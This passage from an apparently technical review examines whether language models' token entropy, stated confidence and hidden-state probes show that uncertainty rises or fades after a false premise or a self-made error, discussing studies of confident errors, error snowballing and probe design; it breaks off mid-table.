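A model can also state near-total confidence in answers that change from one sample to the next. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device model that Apple makes available to developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, and declined to answer or challenged the premise on the other 30.9%. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so the false premises changed its behaviour, although the controls were different questions rather than corrected versions of the same ones. Three other small models gave confident answers to between 7.3% and 26.4% of the false-premise questions.

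Apple's interface doesn't expose the model's token probabilities, and the model's stated confidence was useless as a substitute. It averaged 98.8 on ordinary factual questions and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. Sampling five answers and abstaining when they disagreed reduced confident answers on 76 false-premise items from 75.0% to 2.6%. The model's answers were therefore usually inconsistent, even though it stated high confidence in each. But with the same method, the model answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions, so it would probably have been inconsistent on many of these topics without a false premise.

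### Misleading passages and confident errors

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) tests the effect of relevant true context as well as misleading context. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that include supporting passages. The models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Fanar-9B, an Arabic-centred model. Each model's answers were sampled 15 times per question in each of three conditions: with no context, with a correct passage, and with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. The share of right answers moved towards 100% with correct passages and towards zero with misleading ones.

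The uncertainty analysis used questions that a model mostly answered correctly without context and mostly answered incorrectly after a misleading passage. If the model had detected a conflict between the passage and its stored knowledge, its uncertainty should have risen. Instead, the distribution of uncertainty scores narrowed and shifted downwards in all three models, most strongly in Gemma and only slightly in Fanar. Uncertainty stayed fairly stable in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which was tested separately.

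Their score differs from token entropy. It uses the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

EU = K / Σ (a_k + 1),

where a_1 to a_K are the K largest logits at a token. Zhou and colleagues then averaged the lowest values in each answer, so the reported figure describes the most certain part of the answer. Adding the same number to every logit lowers EU but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With two candidate tokens whose logits are 10 and 8, EU is 2/20, or 0.10. With logits of 20 and 18, it is 2/40, or 0.05. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. A fall in EU after misleading context therefore doesn't guarantee a fall in entropy.

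The instructions may also have encouraged confident errors. The researchers instructed the model to answer only from the provided sources when the prompt included a passage, but not when it had no context. A model that followed this instruction would give the passage's answer regardless of what it had learned in training. The researchers also selected questions on which the passage had clearly swayed the model, which excluded cases where the model was split between two answers and uncertainty was most likely to be high. The result still shows that a wrong answer taken from false context can come with low uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how false context affects uncertainty on average.

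Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was reliable. Their main version averaged the hidden states of several tokens, many of them chosen for high or low EU. This table compares its AUROC with that of the answer's average token log-probability:

| Model | Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar-9B | Log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
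| Fanar-9B | Probe | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Probe | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.786 |

The probes did much better than log-probability on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but about the same on TriviaQA. Another score based on logits beat every probe for Gemma on TruthfulQA, reaching 0.790. The probe figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several ways of choosing tokens and reported the best. More importantly, these tests covered only answers given without added context. They support using hidden states to detect unreliable answers in general, but they don't show that a probe would catch the confident errors that misleading passages caused.

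### Why the findings conflict

Yuan and colleagues found more uncertainty in hallucinated answers, while Zhou and colleagues found that misled models were at least as certain as before. These results are compatible, because Yuan and colleagues compared different answers to false-premise questions, and Zhou and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with and without false context. Xu and Ma's result concerns the surprisal of questions, which can be high because of phrasing even when the answer has low entropy.

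Output uncertainty also depends on whether the false text supplies an answer. In the Pythia experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, the false statements concerned other facts, so the model had no wrong answer to copy, and its entropy rose. In the experiments by Fastowski and Kasneci and by Zhou and colleagues, the false context contained or suggested a specific wrong answer, and a model that adopts such an answer can be very certain of it.

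The result probably also depends on what the model learned in training. If it learned that Kubrick directed the film, a false statement adds a second candidate, and entropy rises until one of the two is clearly more probable. If it didn't, the statement may lower entropy by supplying a name. Zhou and colleagues found that correct passages lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had mostly got wrong without context. False passages might well do the same, but they wrote misleading passages only for questions that the models could already answer.

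Another difference is that Pythia is a base model, trained only to continue text, while the experiments on answers to questions mostly used chat models, which are trained further to act as assistants. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested base and chat versions of three models on simple factual questions. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered accuracy by 28 to 57 percentage points in the base versions and by 12 to 24 points in the chat versions. These figures measure accuracy, but a model that answers correctly more often after a false statement will also have a different distribution over answers.

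Chat models have often learned stock refusals and corrections. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that trained refusals can have entropy as low as that of confident correct answers, and that confident inventions can also have low entropy. Low entropy after a false premise may therefore mean either that the model accepted the premise or that it began a stock correction. Stock corrections might explain part of the pattern in Yuan and colleagues' data, since they would make the sound answers look especially certain.

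### Matching true and false premises

A fair comparison changes the truth of a statement and as little else as possible. The closest match so far is *MisleadQA*, for which Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct and a false context. To make the false context, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one and changed no other words. On questions that six open models had answered correctly without context, the false context led them to that wrong answer in 75.4% of cases.

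The study recorded only which option each model chose, so it provides no direct evidence about uncertainty. But its design is well suited to measuring uncertainty. The models assign a probability to each of the five options, so a researcher could compute the entropy over these options after the true statement and after the false one, without having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

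MisleadQA also includes true statements that contain the wrong answer, such as a state's minimum wage for a different year from the one in the question. These led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, so a model can move towards a wrong answer in the context even when the context is true. The rate was highest, at 73.6%, for true statements about something else with the same name.

Word repetition explains some of this. Liu and Chu measured how much more probable a sentence becomes when it has already appeared in the prompt. In six models, its average log-probability per token rose by 2.02, meaning each token became roughly seven times as probable if they used natural logarithms. This happened with both true and false statements. Turning off 2% to 4% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, roughly halved the increase.

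In the same study, true context sometimes lowered accuracy more than false context did. The base version of Gemma-2-9B answered 57.0% of questions correctly without context, 29.3% after a false statement about the subject, and 7.6% after a true statement about a different subject. A drop in accuracy between no context and false context therefore may not be due to the falsehood, because a true but distracting sentence can also lower accuracy. For the Eiffel Tower example, a useful control would mention Rome without placing the tower there.

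The mere presence of added text can affect a model's uncertainty. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same pieces of partial reasoning under different context conditions, and on average it stated lower confidence in the baseline condition than in the others. Stated confidence is an unreliable guide to the other signals, but token entropy could also be sensitive to extra context. This is a concern for Zhou and colleagues' comparison, because their correct and invented contexts probably differed in length and style as well as truth. They took the correct contexts from the datasets but asked GPT-4.1 mini to invent a "short" context.

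To balance word frequency, an experimenter could combine "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" and "The Colosseum stands in Rome" with versions that swap the cities. Each city then appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so its frequency has no net effect on the comparison. Plausibility is harder to balance. A false statement usually has higher surprisal than a true one, but a popular misconception may have lower surprisal than its correction. A study that uses only implausible falsehoods can't separate the effect of being false from the effect of being unexpected.

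### Text the model would not have written

True text can raise a chat model's entropy if it comes from another source. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other chat models. Its token entropy was lowest on its own answers. They repeated the test with every pairing of the five models, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own text, so the first result wasn't just due to Llama's answers being easier to predict.

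This advantage was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In models with about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (0.14 to 0.58 bits) lower on a model's own text than on text from other models. This difference is not far from the gap of about 0.5 that Ravfogel and colleagues measured between false and true context in Pythia. Their comparison avoids the problem because Pythia wrote neither context, and because the base version of Llama had almost no such advantage on text from its chat version. But if an experimenter let a chat model write the Paris continuation and supplied the Rome continuation, authorship alone could produce a similar gap.

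G. and Lindsey also tested how a model continues from an opening that doesn't fit its plans. They placed opening words, called a prefill, at the start of the model's reply. The prefill "Haggis is" followed a request either to describe haggis or to think of any food and describe it. Both requests allow an answer about haggis, so the experiment involved no falsehood. They averaged token entropy from the 6th to the 300th token of the reply and repeated the test for eight topics.

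The chat model had higher entropy after the open request in all eight topics. It tends to settle on a particular food before it writes the first word, and the prefill usually names a different one. The base model showed the opposite pattern. G. and Lindsey suggest that the base model had not settled on a food, so the prefill narrowed its options.

A false premise could have the same two effects. A chat model that was about to write about Paris, or to correct the user, might become less certain when the text says Rome instead. But a base model might become more certain, because Rome rules out many other continuations. The prefill result is also an average over almost 300 tokens, so we can't tell from it whether the chat model's extra entropy persisted or occurred mostly near the start.

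Surprise seems to cause at least part of the rise. The researchers appended single tokens to fixed contexts and compared the entropy before and after, which gave an approximately linear relation:

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprisal, and ΔH is the change in entropy. The slope a was similar in chat and web text, so a token that was more surprising than expected tended to raise entropy in both. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where even a token with exactly the expected surprisal was followed by lower entropy. When the researchers shifted the model's hidden states along a direction that tracks surprise, entropy rose with shifts towards high surprise and fell with shifts towards low surprise, so the relation is probably causal.

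"Rome" is a very surprising word after "The Eiffel Tower stands in", so this mechanism would raise entropy even if the model had no representation of truth. An unexpected true statement could also raise entropy. To isolate the effect of falsehood in a chat model, an experimenter should supply both the true and the false premise, put them in the same speaker's turn, and choose true statements that the model finds as surprising as the false ones.

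## Errors and token uncertainty over a long continuation

Researchers can measure uncertainty at every token of a long continuation, which could show directly whether it builds up. But most studies of long continuations count errors, and errors can accumulate while uncertainty stays level or even falls, as in the example of the untruthful arithmetic agents.

### Mistakes that follow from a first mistake

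A model that has given a wrong answer will often give a false reason for it, even if it would reject that reason when asked about it separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of twelve flights connects two cities. These questions are hard to answer in one step, but both models answered Yes or No in the first token more than 95% of the time and then explained the answer. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

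In one example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it isn't. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them in a separate session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Most of these false claims therefore seem to come from the wrong first answer rather than from missing knowledge.

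The figure for prime numbers may be somewhat inflated. The correct answer to every check about a factor was No, and the models had also wrongly answered No to the original question. A general bias towards No could explain both answers. The senator and flight questions don't have this problem, because the models' original wrong answer was Yes.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, but one of their results is indirect evidence of it. They repeated the test at a temperature of 0.9, at which the model often picks tokens other than the most probable one, and the error rates stayed about as high. If GPT-4 had been nearly undecided between Yes and No, the higher temperature should have moved its error rate from 83% towards 50%. So it was probably fairly certain of most of its wrong first answers. The result doesn't show how certain it was of later tokens.

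Another test from 2023 gave GPT-4 between 0 and 1,024 false sums of single-digit numbers, followed by an unfinished sum, with 100 trials at each length. The number of wrong completions rose between 0 and 32 false sums, fell between 32 and 128, and rose again between 128 and 1,024, but it never exceeded 38 in 100. A count of 38 has a standard error of about 5, so some of this unevenness may be noise. In ten trials, GPT-4 commented on the sequence instead of completing it. Eight of these came after exactly two false sums, and none came after more than four.

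GPT-4 still gave the right sum most of the time after a thousand falsehoods. Bayesian reasoning about unreliable sources would predict a much stronger reaction, since two or three falsehoods should have been enough to identify the source as unreliable.

The effect was stronger in a companion test of GPT-3.5, which used up to ten wrong answers to two-option factual questions. Under most instructions, the model's next answer was rarely wrong after two wrong answers, but it was wrong about 70% of the time after ten. When instructed to answer either consistently right or consistently wrong, the model gave a wrong answer more than 90% of the time after only four wrong answers.

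When answers are sampled from two options at the model's unmodified probabilities, a 70% error rate allows an average entropy of at most 0.88 bits, and a 90% error rate at most 0.47 bits. So under the instruction to be consistent, the model made the most errors at a point where it could no longer be very uncertain. In between, its average entropy may have come close to 1 bit, or it may have stayed low if the model was certain of the right option on some questions and of the wrong option on others.

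### Changing earlier answers and rerunning a later one

When a model writes freely, items that follow many mistakes are more likely to be wrong. This correlation could arise even if one error doesn't cause the next, because weaker models and harder problems produce more errors throughout. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured the correlation and then ran an experiment to find its cause.

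One study used six kinds of task whose long answers have exactly one correct form, so a program can mark every item. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the items so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Models trained to reason before answering were no more resistant to their earlier mistakes than ordinary chat models.

The experiment used the simplest of the tasks, in which the model replaces every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and vice versa). The sequences averaged about 97 letters. Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the input, so a mistake never changes the right answer for later letters. The models still got only 37.8% of the letters right on average.

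Amit and colleagues took a model's own answer up to some chosen position, left the prompt as it was, and edited the earlier letters. They either corrupted right letters by putting random wrong ones in their place or repaired wrong letters. The model then generated the letter at the chosen position again, and they compared the result with what it produced after the unedited answer:

D = Y_edited − Y_original

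Y is 1 if the regenerated letter is right and 0 if it is wrong, so D is −1, 0 or 1. Both results come from the same model, sequence and position, which removes differences in difficulty. The analysis covered 51,260 regenerated letters, 4,910 of them after unedited answers. It gave these average changes in the chance of a right letter, in percentage points:

| Where the edits fell | After corruption | After repair |
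| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the answer so far | −23.1 | +11.7 |
| Among the last ten letters | −23.8 | +6.3 |

So earlier errors cause later ones, at least in this task, and corrupting the answer hurt more than repairing it helped. These interventions are considerably stronger evidence than the correlation.

Amit and colleagues also conclude that the accuracy of the whole answer so far matters about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters, with slopes of 0.37 and 0.19 after adjusting each effect for the other. But these slopes are per unit of the share of correct letters, and moving that share from 100% to zero means changing every letter so far for the whole answer, but only ten for the recent letters. If 60 letters have come so far, these slopes imply that one error far back lowers later accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, and one among the last ten lowers it by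 about 2.5. A recent error therefore does more damage than an old one, but old errors still matter and there are more of them.

After adjustment for earlier accuracy, the chance of a correct letter still fell by about 43 percentage points on average as the answer grew, and 95% of this fall came within the first 67 letters. The researchers didn't randomise length, so this is only an association. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of a correct letter early in an answer was 92% if everything before it was right and 25% if everything was wrong. At the greatest lengths, the chance was between 2% and 23% at every level of earlier accuracy. The gap between clean and corrupted answers shrank from 67 points to at most 21, mainly because accuracy also fell in clean answers.

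The DNA task is an imperfect stand-in for a false premise. To write the next letter, a model has to keep its place in a long string, and its recent output probably helps it do that. Random wrong letters might make it lose its place, which is different from accepting a falsehood and building on it. The experiment also recorded only whether the regenerated letter was right. Recording the probabilities the models assigned to each of the four letters could have shown whether corruption made them less certain or only less accurate.

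### Confidence late in a long answer

In a separate analysis, Amit and colleagues tracked the model's confidence through the answer using expected calibration error. This measure groups items by the model's confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For example, if a model is 90% confident in a set of items but gets only 40% of them right, the error is 0.5. They used each item's average token probability as its confidence, and found that the calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answer to above 0.5 near the end.

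Accuracy falls over the same stretch, so the natural explanation is that confidence falls much less. If the models were overconfident in every group, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus the calibration error, which is above 0.5 near the end. The models would then have remained fairly confident as their accuracy fell.

Calibration error can rise even as a model becomes less certain. If accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and confidence from 0.9 to 0.65, the calibration error grows from 0.2 to 0.55. The trend also depends on how researchers convert the model's scores into confidence. When Amit and colleagues replaced each score with the past success rate of similar scores, the calibration error was high at first and then fell. Their result is good evidence that uncertainty doesn't increase as much as errors do, but weaker evidence about whether it rises at all.

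The wording of longer answers to false-premise questions shows a similar mismatch. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The same models did only slightly worse with reasoning switched off or reduced.

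The researchers then read 240 cases in which one of two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and it did so more often when the query asserted the claim more strongly. In 82% of those uncertain cases, or roughly 112 of the 240, the model made small factual errors while collecting evidence, which led to a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion.

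In nearly half of these failures, the working contained doubts and accumulating errors, but the conclusion was confident. That looks like absorption, at least in the wording. But the sample contained only failures, and reasoning about a true claim may also start with some doubt and end in a firm conclusion. If so, the gap between false and true claims might not shrink at all. Written doubts, like stated confidence, are also weak evidence about token entropy.

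### Entropy where an error begins

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured token entropy around errors. They gave mathematics competition problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and split its working into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, with some human checking. The researchers defined the start of an error as an invalid segment that follows a valid one. More than 85% of errors began within the first 30% of the working.

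Average token entropy spiked in the segment where an error began. It was also higher overall in invalid segments than in valid ones, and the difference was highly significant. That difference doesn't show that uncertainty builds up after an error, because a spike in the first invalid segment could raise the invalid average by itself. For example, if entropy is usually 0.4 bits, rises to 0.9 in the first invalid segment and returns to 0.4 in the second, the two invalid segments average 0.65 bits.

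The entropy spike at the onset of the error suggests that uncertainty doesn't build up as the model continues. Entropy was higher there than in nearby segments, so it came down again afterwards, and Zhu and colleagues describe uncertainty elsewhere in the working as stable. They do write that entropy remains higher in later invalid segments, but they don't report how it changes with distance from the first error.

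The judge assessed each segment in light of the segments before it and labelled it invalid if it introduced an error. If a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and then correctly adds 6 to get 60, only the first step introduces an error. The second step can still count as valid, even though it rests on a falsehood. A later invalid segment would therefore be one that introduces another error, so its high entropy may come from that new error rather than the earlier one.

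Many of the segments that build on an earlier mistake are probably in the valid group. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong solutions were much longer than right ones, mostly because of what came after the first error. Yet 43.5% of the wrong solutions contained exactly one invalid segment, so the rest of their segments were labelled valid, and valid segments mostly had low entropy. This suggests that the model usually continued from its own mistakes without much uncertainty. The evidence is only suggestive because the valid group also includes segments that don't rest on a mistake, and the study doesn't report the two kinds separately.

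Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment before an error and sampled new continuations from there. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one of these continuations reached the right answer. In those cases the model could have continued correctly or incorrectly from that point, so its uncertainty probably led to the error rather than resulting from it.

A basic identity about entropy explains why such a spike would be brief. Let A be a choice, such as which method to use, and B everything that the model writes after making it. Their joint entropy is

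H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A).

A model's uncertainty about a choice appears in the tokens that express it. After that, only the uncertainty about how to continue given that choice remains. If the model is evenly split between two methods and follows a fixed routine for each, the entropy is 1 bit at the choice and almost zero afterwards, whether the choice was good or bad.

### The next token and the final answer

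On this account, right choices should also come with spikes in uncertainty, and Grünefeld and colleagues give an example. They gave a small reasoning model, Qwen 3, two versions of a dice problem that asked how much more likely one outcome was than another. In both versions, the model considered answering with either the difference between the probabilities or their ratio. It wrongly chose the ratio in one version, and its uncertainty at that point reached about 2.4 times the local average. Its uncertainty also peaked where it correctly chose the difference in the other version. The largest peaks in both solutions came at the opening and at the heading of the final answer, where the model made no error.

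Their main analysis compared right and wrong solutions from five models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Next-token entropy fell over the course of the solution whether the answer was right or wrong. In wrong solutions it was generally higher in the early, middle and late parts, and it fell less. (The paper's discussion describes the wrong solutions as having the steeper slope, but this contradicts its abstract and its detailed results.)

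If entropy falls less over wrong solutions than over correct ones, the gap between them should widen, as we would expect if uncertainty accumulated. This is the best evidence for accumulation in the studies of reasoning, but it has two serious weaknesses. The first is again the difficulty of the problem, which can keep entropy high throughout even if the error has no effect. Entropy is higher early in wrong solutions, which fits this explanation, although errors often begin early too.

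The other weakness is that the slope depends on length. If entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.4 bits over 200 tokens, it falls by 0.003 bits per token. The same drop over 300 tokens is only 0.002 bits per token. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so they could have a shallower slope even if they ended at the same entropy as right ones.

Most of Grünefeld and colleagues' measures of uncertainty about the final answer were higher in wrong solutions too, but by less than for the next token. One was lower:

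U = ‖∇_θ p(y | v_<t, θ)‖²

Here y is either the next token or the final answer. U is large if small changes to the model's parameters, θ, would greatly change the probability of y given the prefix. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret a low U as a sign that the training data supports y well. In wrong solutions, U was higher than usual for the next token but lower than usual for the final answer. The model seemed to be taking poorly supported steps towards an answer that its training supported well.

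In Llama 3.1, U for the next token stayed high throughout wrong solutions, which resembles a constant offset. In the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen and Qwen 3, U fell more steeply as the solution went on when the solution was wrong than when it was right, which resembles absorption.

This is a reason to doubt that one answer holds for all language models, but it isn't conclusive. The two reasoning models had only 1.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, and Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations behind U can't be strictly verified.

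The curves for the final answer are also limited for studying false premises because they track only the answer the model went on to give, even when that answer is wrong. In the Roman tower example, this would be like tracking the probability of "Rome" but not how much probability "Paris" keeps. A researcher can compute both if they know the right answer in advance.

### Biographies that agree on a fabrication

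Problem-solving has a fixed goal, and a wrong step may eventually contradict the facts given in the problem. Open-ended text has fewer such checks. In an example from *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), a model writing the biography of a historical figure got the person's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. Further samples were very similar to the first, so a measure based on their agreement would have indicated low uncertainty. But when the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

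Fan and colleagues turned this check into a score. The model breaks its own text into single claims and writes up to three short questions about each. It then answers these questions several times without seeing the text. For a claim c with a set of questions Q, the score is

F(c) = 1 − (1/|Q|) Σ X(q),

where X(q) is the share of the answers to question q that contradict what the text has claimed so far. If the shares for three questions are 0, 0.5 and 1, F is 0.5.

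On biographies, many about lesser-known people, the average score ranged from 0.679 for a Mistral model to 0.927 for GPT-4o. On more popular topics, it ranged from 0.911 to 0.974. The models therefore contradicted their own biographies in roughly 7% to 32% of their separate answers. These figures are probably rather noisy, because the same model wrote the text, questions and answers and judged the contradictions.

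The example supports the claim that a model can write consistently about something on which its answers vary elsewhere. That is one part of the case for absorption, but the example doesn't show that uncertainty fades as the text continues. If nearly all the samples named the same wrong profession at the outset, the request for a biography never produced much uncertainty about the profession, so there was little to absorb. The short question may have drawn more varied answers just because it was a different prompt. One could separate these explanations by asking about the profession after every sentence, with the biography so far in the prompt, and seeing how quickly the answers converge.

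It is also unclear how often samples agree on the same fabrication. When Fan and colleagues compared ways of finding false claims, counting how many other samples supported a claim worked better on average than token entropy. Counting support couldn't have worked well if models usually repeated the same fabrications in every sample.

Their method for scoring uncertainty can't show whether uncertainty accumulates, because the formula itself builds in some accumulation. It adds up the values of 1 − F for a claim and all earlier claims, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. If 1 − F is 0.2 for every claim and each weight is 0.8 times the one before, the sum is 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over the first four claims and approaches 1, even though every claim is equally faithful. The score may still be a sensible way to warn readers about text that follows a fabrication.

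### How a reasoning error differs from a supplied premise

Most of the measurements of entropy along a continuation concern errors that models made themselves. They carry over to a false premise from a user or an experimenter only in part, because the two enter the text under different conditions:

| | Error in the model's own reasoning | False premise that someone supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy just before it | Often high | Low if the model knows the fact |
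| Surprisal of the false words | Usually low or moderate | High if the model knows the fact |
| Where it occurs | More often on hard problems | Wherever the writer puts it |
| What it conflicts with | Facts and rules given in the problem | Facts learned in training |

Suppose a model is split between two steps and writes the wrong one, to which it gave a probability of 0.4. The surprisal of that step is 1.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits for "Rome" in the first example of the tower. G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens tend to raise the entropy of what follows, so a supplied false premise could raise entropy after the false word when a model's own error would not. The spike that Zhu and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty after a supplied false premise, since it may mostly reflect the model's indecision before the error.

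Uncertainty could also change differently as the text continues. A mistake in a mathematics problem may lead to an impossible result, such as three and a half passengers on a bus, and entropy could rise there even if it had been low for many sentences. A story about the Roman tower may never run into such a conflict. It might if the text mentions the Seine, but the model can avoid the conflict by writing about the Tiber instead.

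A model rarely has a good reason to go along with a false step in a mathematics problem, but a model that writes fluently about a tower falsely placed in Rome could be doing what the user wants. In that case, low entropy doesn't mean that the model has lost track of the truth.

The DNA experiment falls between the two cases. Amit and colleagues inserted the wrong letters themselves, so the errors didn't come from the model or depend on how hard the sequence was. But the letters appeared in the model's answer, as if it had made the mistakes. Measuring entropy after such edits would separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the problem. An experimenter could also insert a false sentence into a longer text and measure entropy after it.

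When the model makes the error itself, the restarts by Zhu and colleagues allow a fairer comparison than whole right and wrong solutions do, because a wrong continuation and a successful one from the same last valid segment share the problem and all the earlier text. A researcher could align the two where they diverge and measure the difference in entropy at each later segment. Zhu and colleagues used the continuations only to test whether the model could still reach the right answer.

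## What hidden-state probes read when a premise is false

Hidden states contain far more information than the next-token predictions the model computes from them, so a false premise could leave a trace in them even when the model continues as fluently as usual. Researchers look for such traces with probes, but what a probe detects depends on how they train and test it.

### How to build a probe

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, collected labelled examples by putting 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and using the same model to label each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. Kazei then recorded each layer's hidden state, a vector of 2,048 numbers, at the last token of each prompt, before the model had generated anything. For each layer, Kazei reduced the vectors to 16 numbers each and fitted a logistic regression,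 a linear classifier that outputs a probability.

The next step is to test the classifier on examples left out of its training. With 2,048 numbers per question and only 784 questions, a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of its training examples, even a random one. Reducing the vectors to 16 numbers makes such a fit much harder. A stricter test leaves out whole topics, because if questions about film awards appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier may succeed by recognising film awards.

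Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden state has only two numbers. True statements have an average state of (3, 1), and false ones an average of (1, 2). The simplest probe uses the difference between these averages, w = (2, −1), as its direction and puts its boundary halfway between them. The score of a hidden state h is then

s = w · h + b = 2h₁ − h₂ − 2.5.

For h = (2.6, 1.2), the score is 5.2 − 1.2 − 2.5 = 1.5. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this into a probability of 0.82 that the statement is true. If a false premise moves the state to (1.8, 1.5), the score falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. But if the premise moves it to (3.6, 3.2), the score is still 1.5, because moving the state at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however far it moves.

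The last step is to compare the probe with simpler methods. If a test set mixes easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training, the model will get nearly all the older ones right and nearly all the newer ones wrong, so a probe for correctness may just detect that a question mentions 2025. Kazei added obscure older questions to separate correctness from age, and trained four other classifiers on features such as each question's words, subject area and expected difficulty. The probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which was within the variation between test sets. Its lead was larger at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, at 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

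The result for correctness doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

### What the label decides

A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels. Researchers have used several kinds of label that could each be taken as a measure of uncertainty, but probes trained on them would give different readings for a question such as "Which river flows past the Eiffel Tower in Rome?"

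| Label | What a high score should mean | Reading to expect for the Roman tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | The statement is true | For "the Tiber", low if the probe tracks the world and high if it tracks the text |
| Correctness | The model's answer will be right | Low if the model is about to accept the premise |
| Answerability | The question has an answer | Low, because there is no such tower |
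| Familiarity | The model has learned a lot about the subject | High, because the Eiffel Tower is famous |

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows how far apart these readings can be. The experiment used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner measured the models' confidence in their answers from token probabilities, and trained a probe for answerability on the hidden states at the end of each prompt. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

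| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The probe separated unanswerable questions from the rest but gave answerable questions nearly the same score whether the model answered them correctly or not. The training labels could have caused this, since all answerable questions had the same label. But when Wagner trained the probe without the wrongly answered questions, it still scored them much more like correctly answered questions than unanswerable ones.

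Hidden states also contain information about correctness. A second probe, trained on correctness, reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger models. In the largest, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a classifier trained on the model's confidence. The same hidden states therefore support both probes' readings, and a rise in one reading after a false premise wouldn't imply a rise in the other.

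High accuracy doesn't establish what a probe reads, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also stresses. Wagner's probe for answerability had an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every model, but a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.87. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical, so a classifier can recognize them by their vocabulary.

### How a premise moves the score of a later statement

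In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of how a probe's scores change after a false premise. They gave models a school science question, some relevant premises and a proposed answer, and trained probes to score whether the answer was right. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The text describes each premise as "correct" or "incorrect". Both premises are true, so calling either one incorrect puts a falsehood in the context.

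One probe for Llama-2-7B, trained on questions without premises, gave these average probabilities that the proposed answer was right:

| Text before the proposed answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
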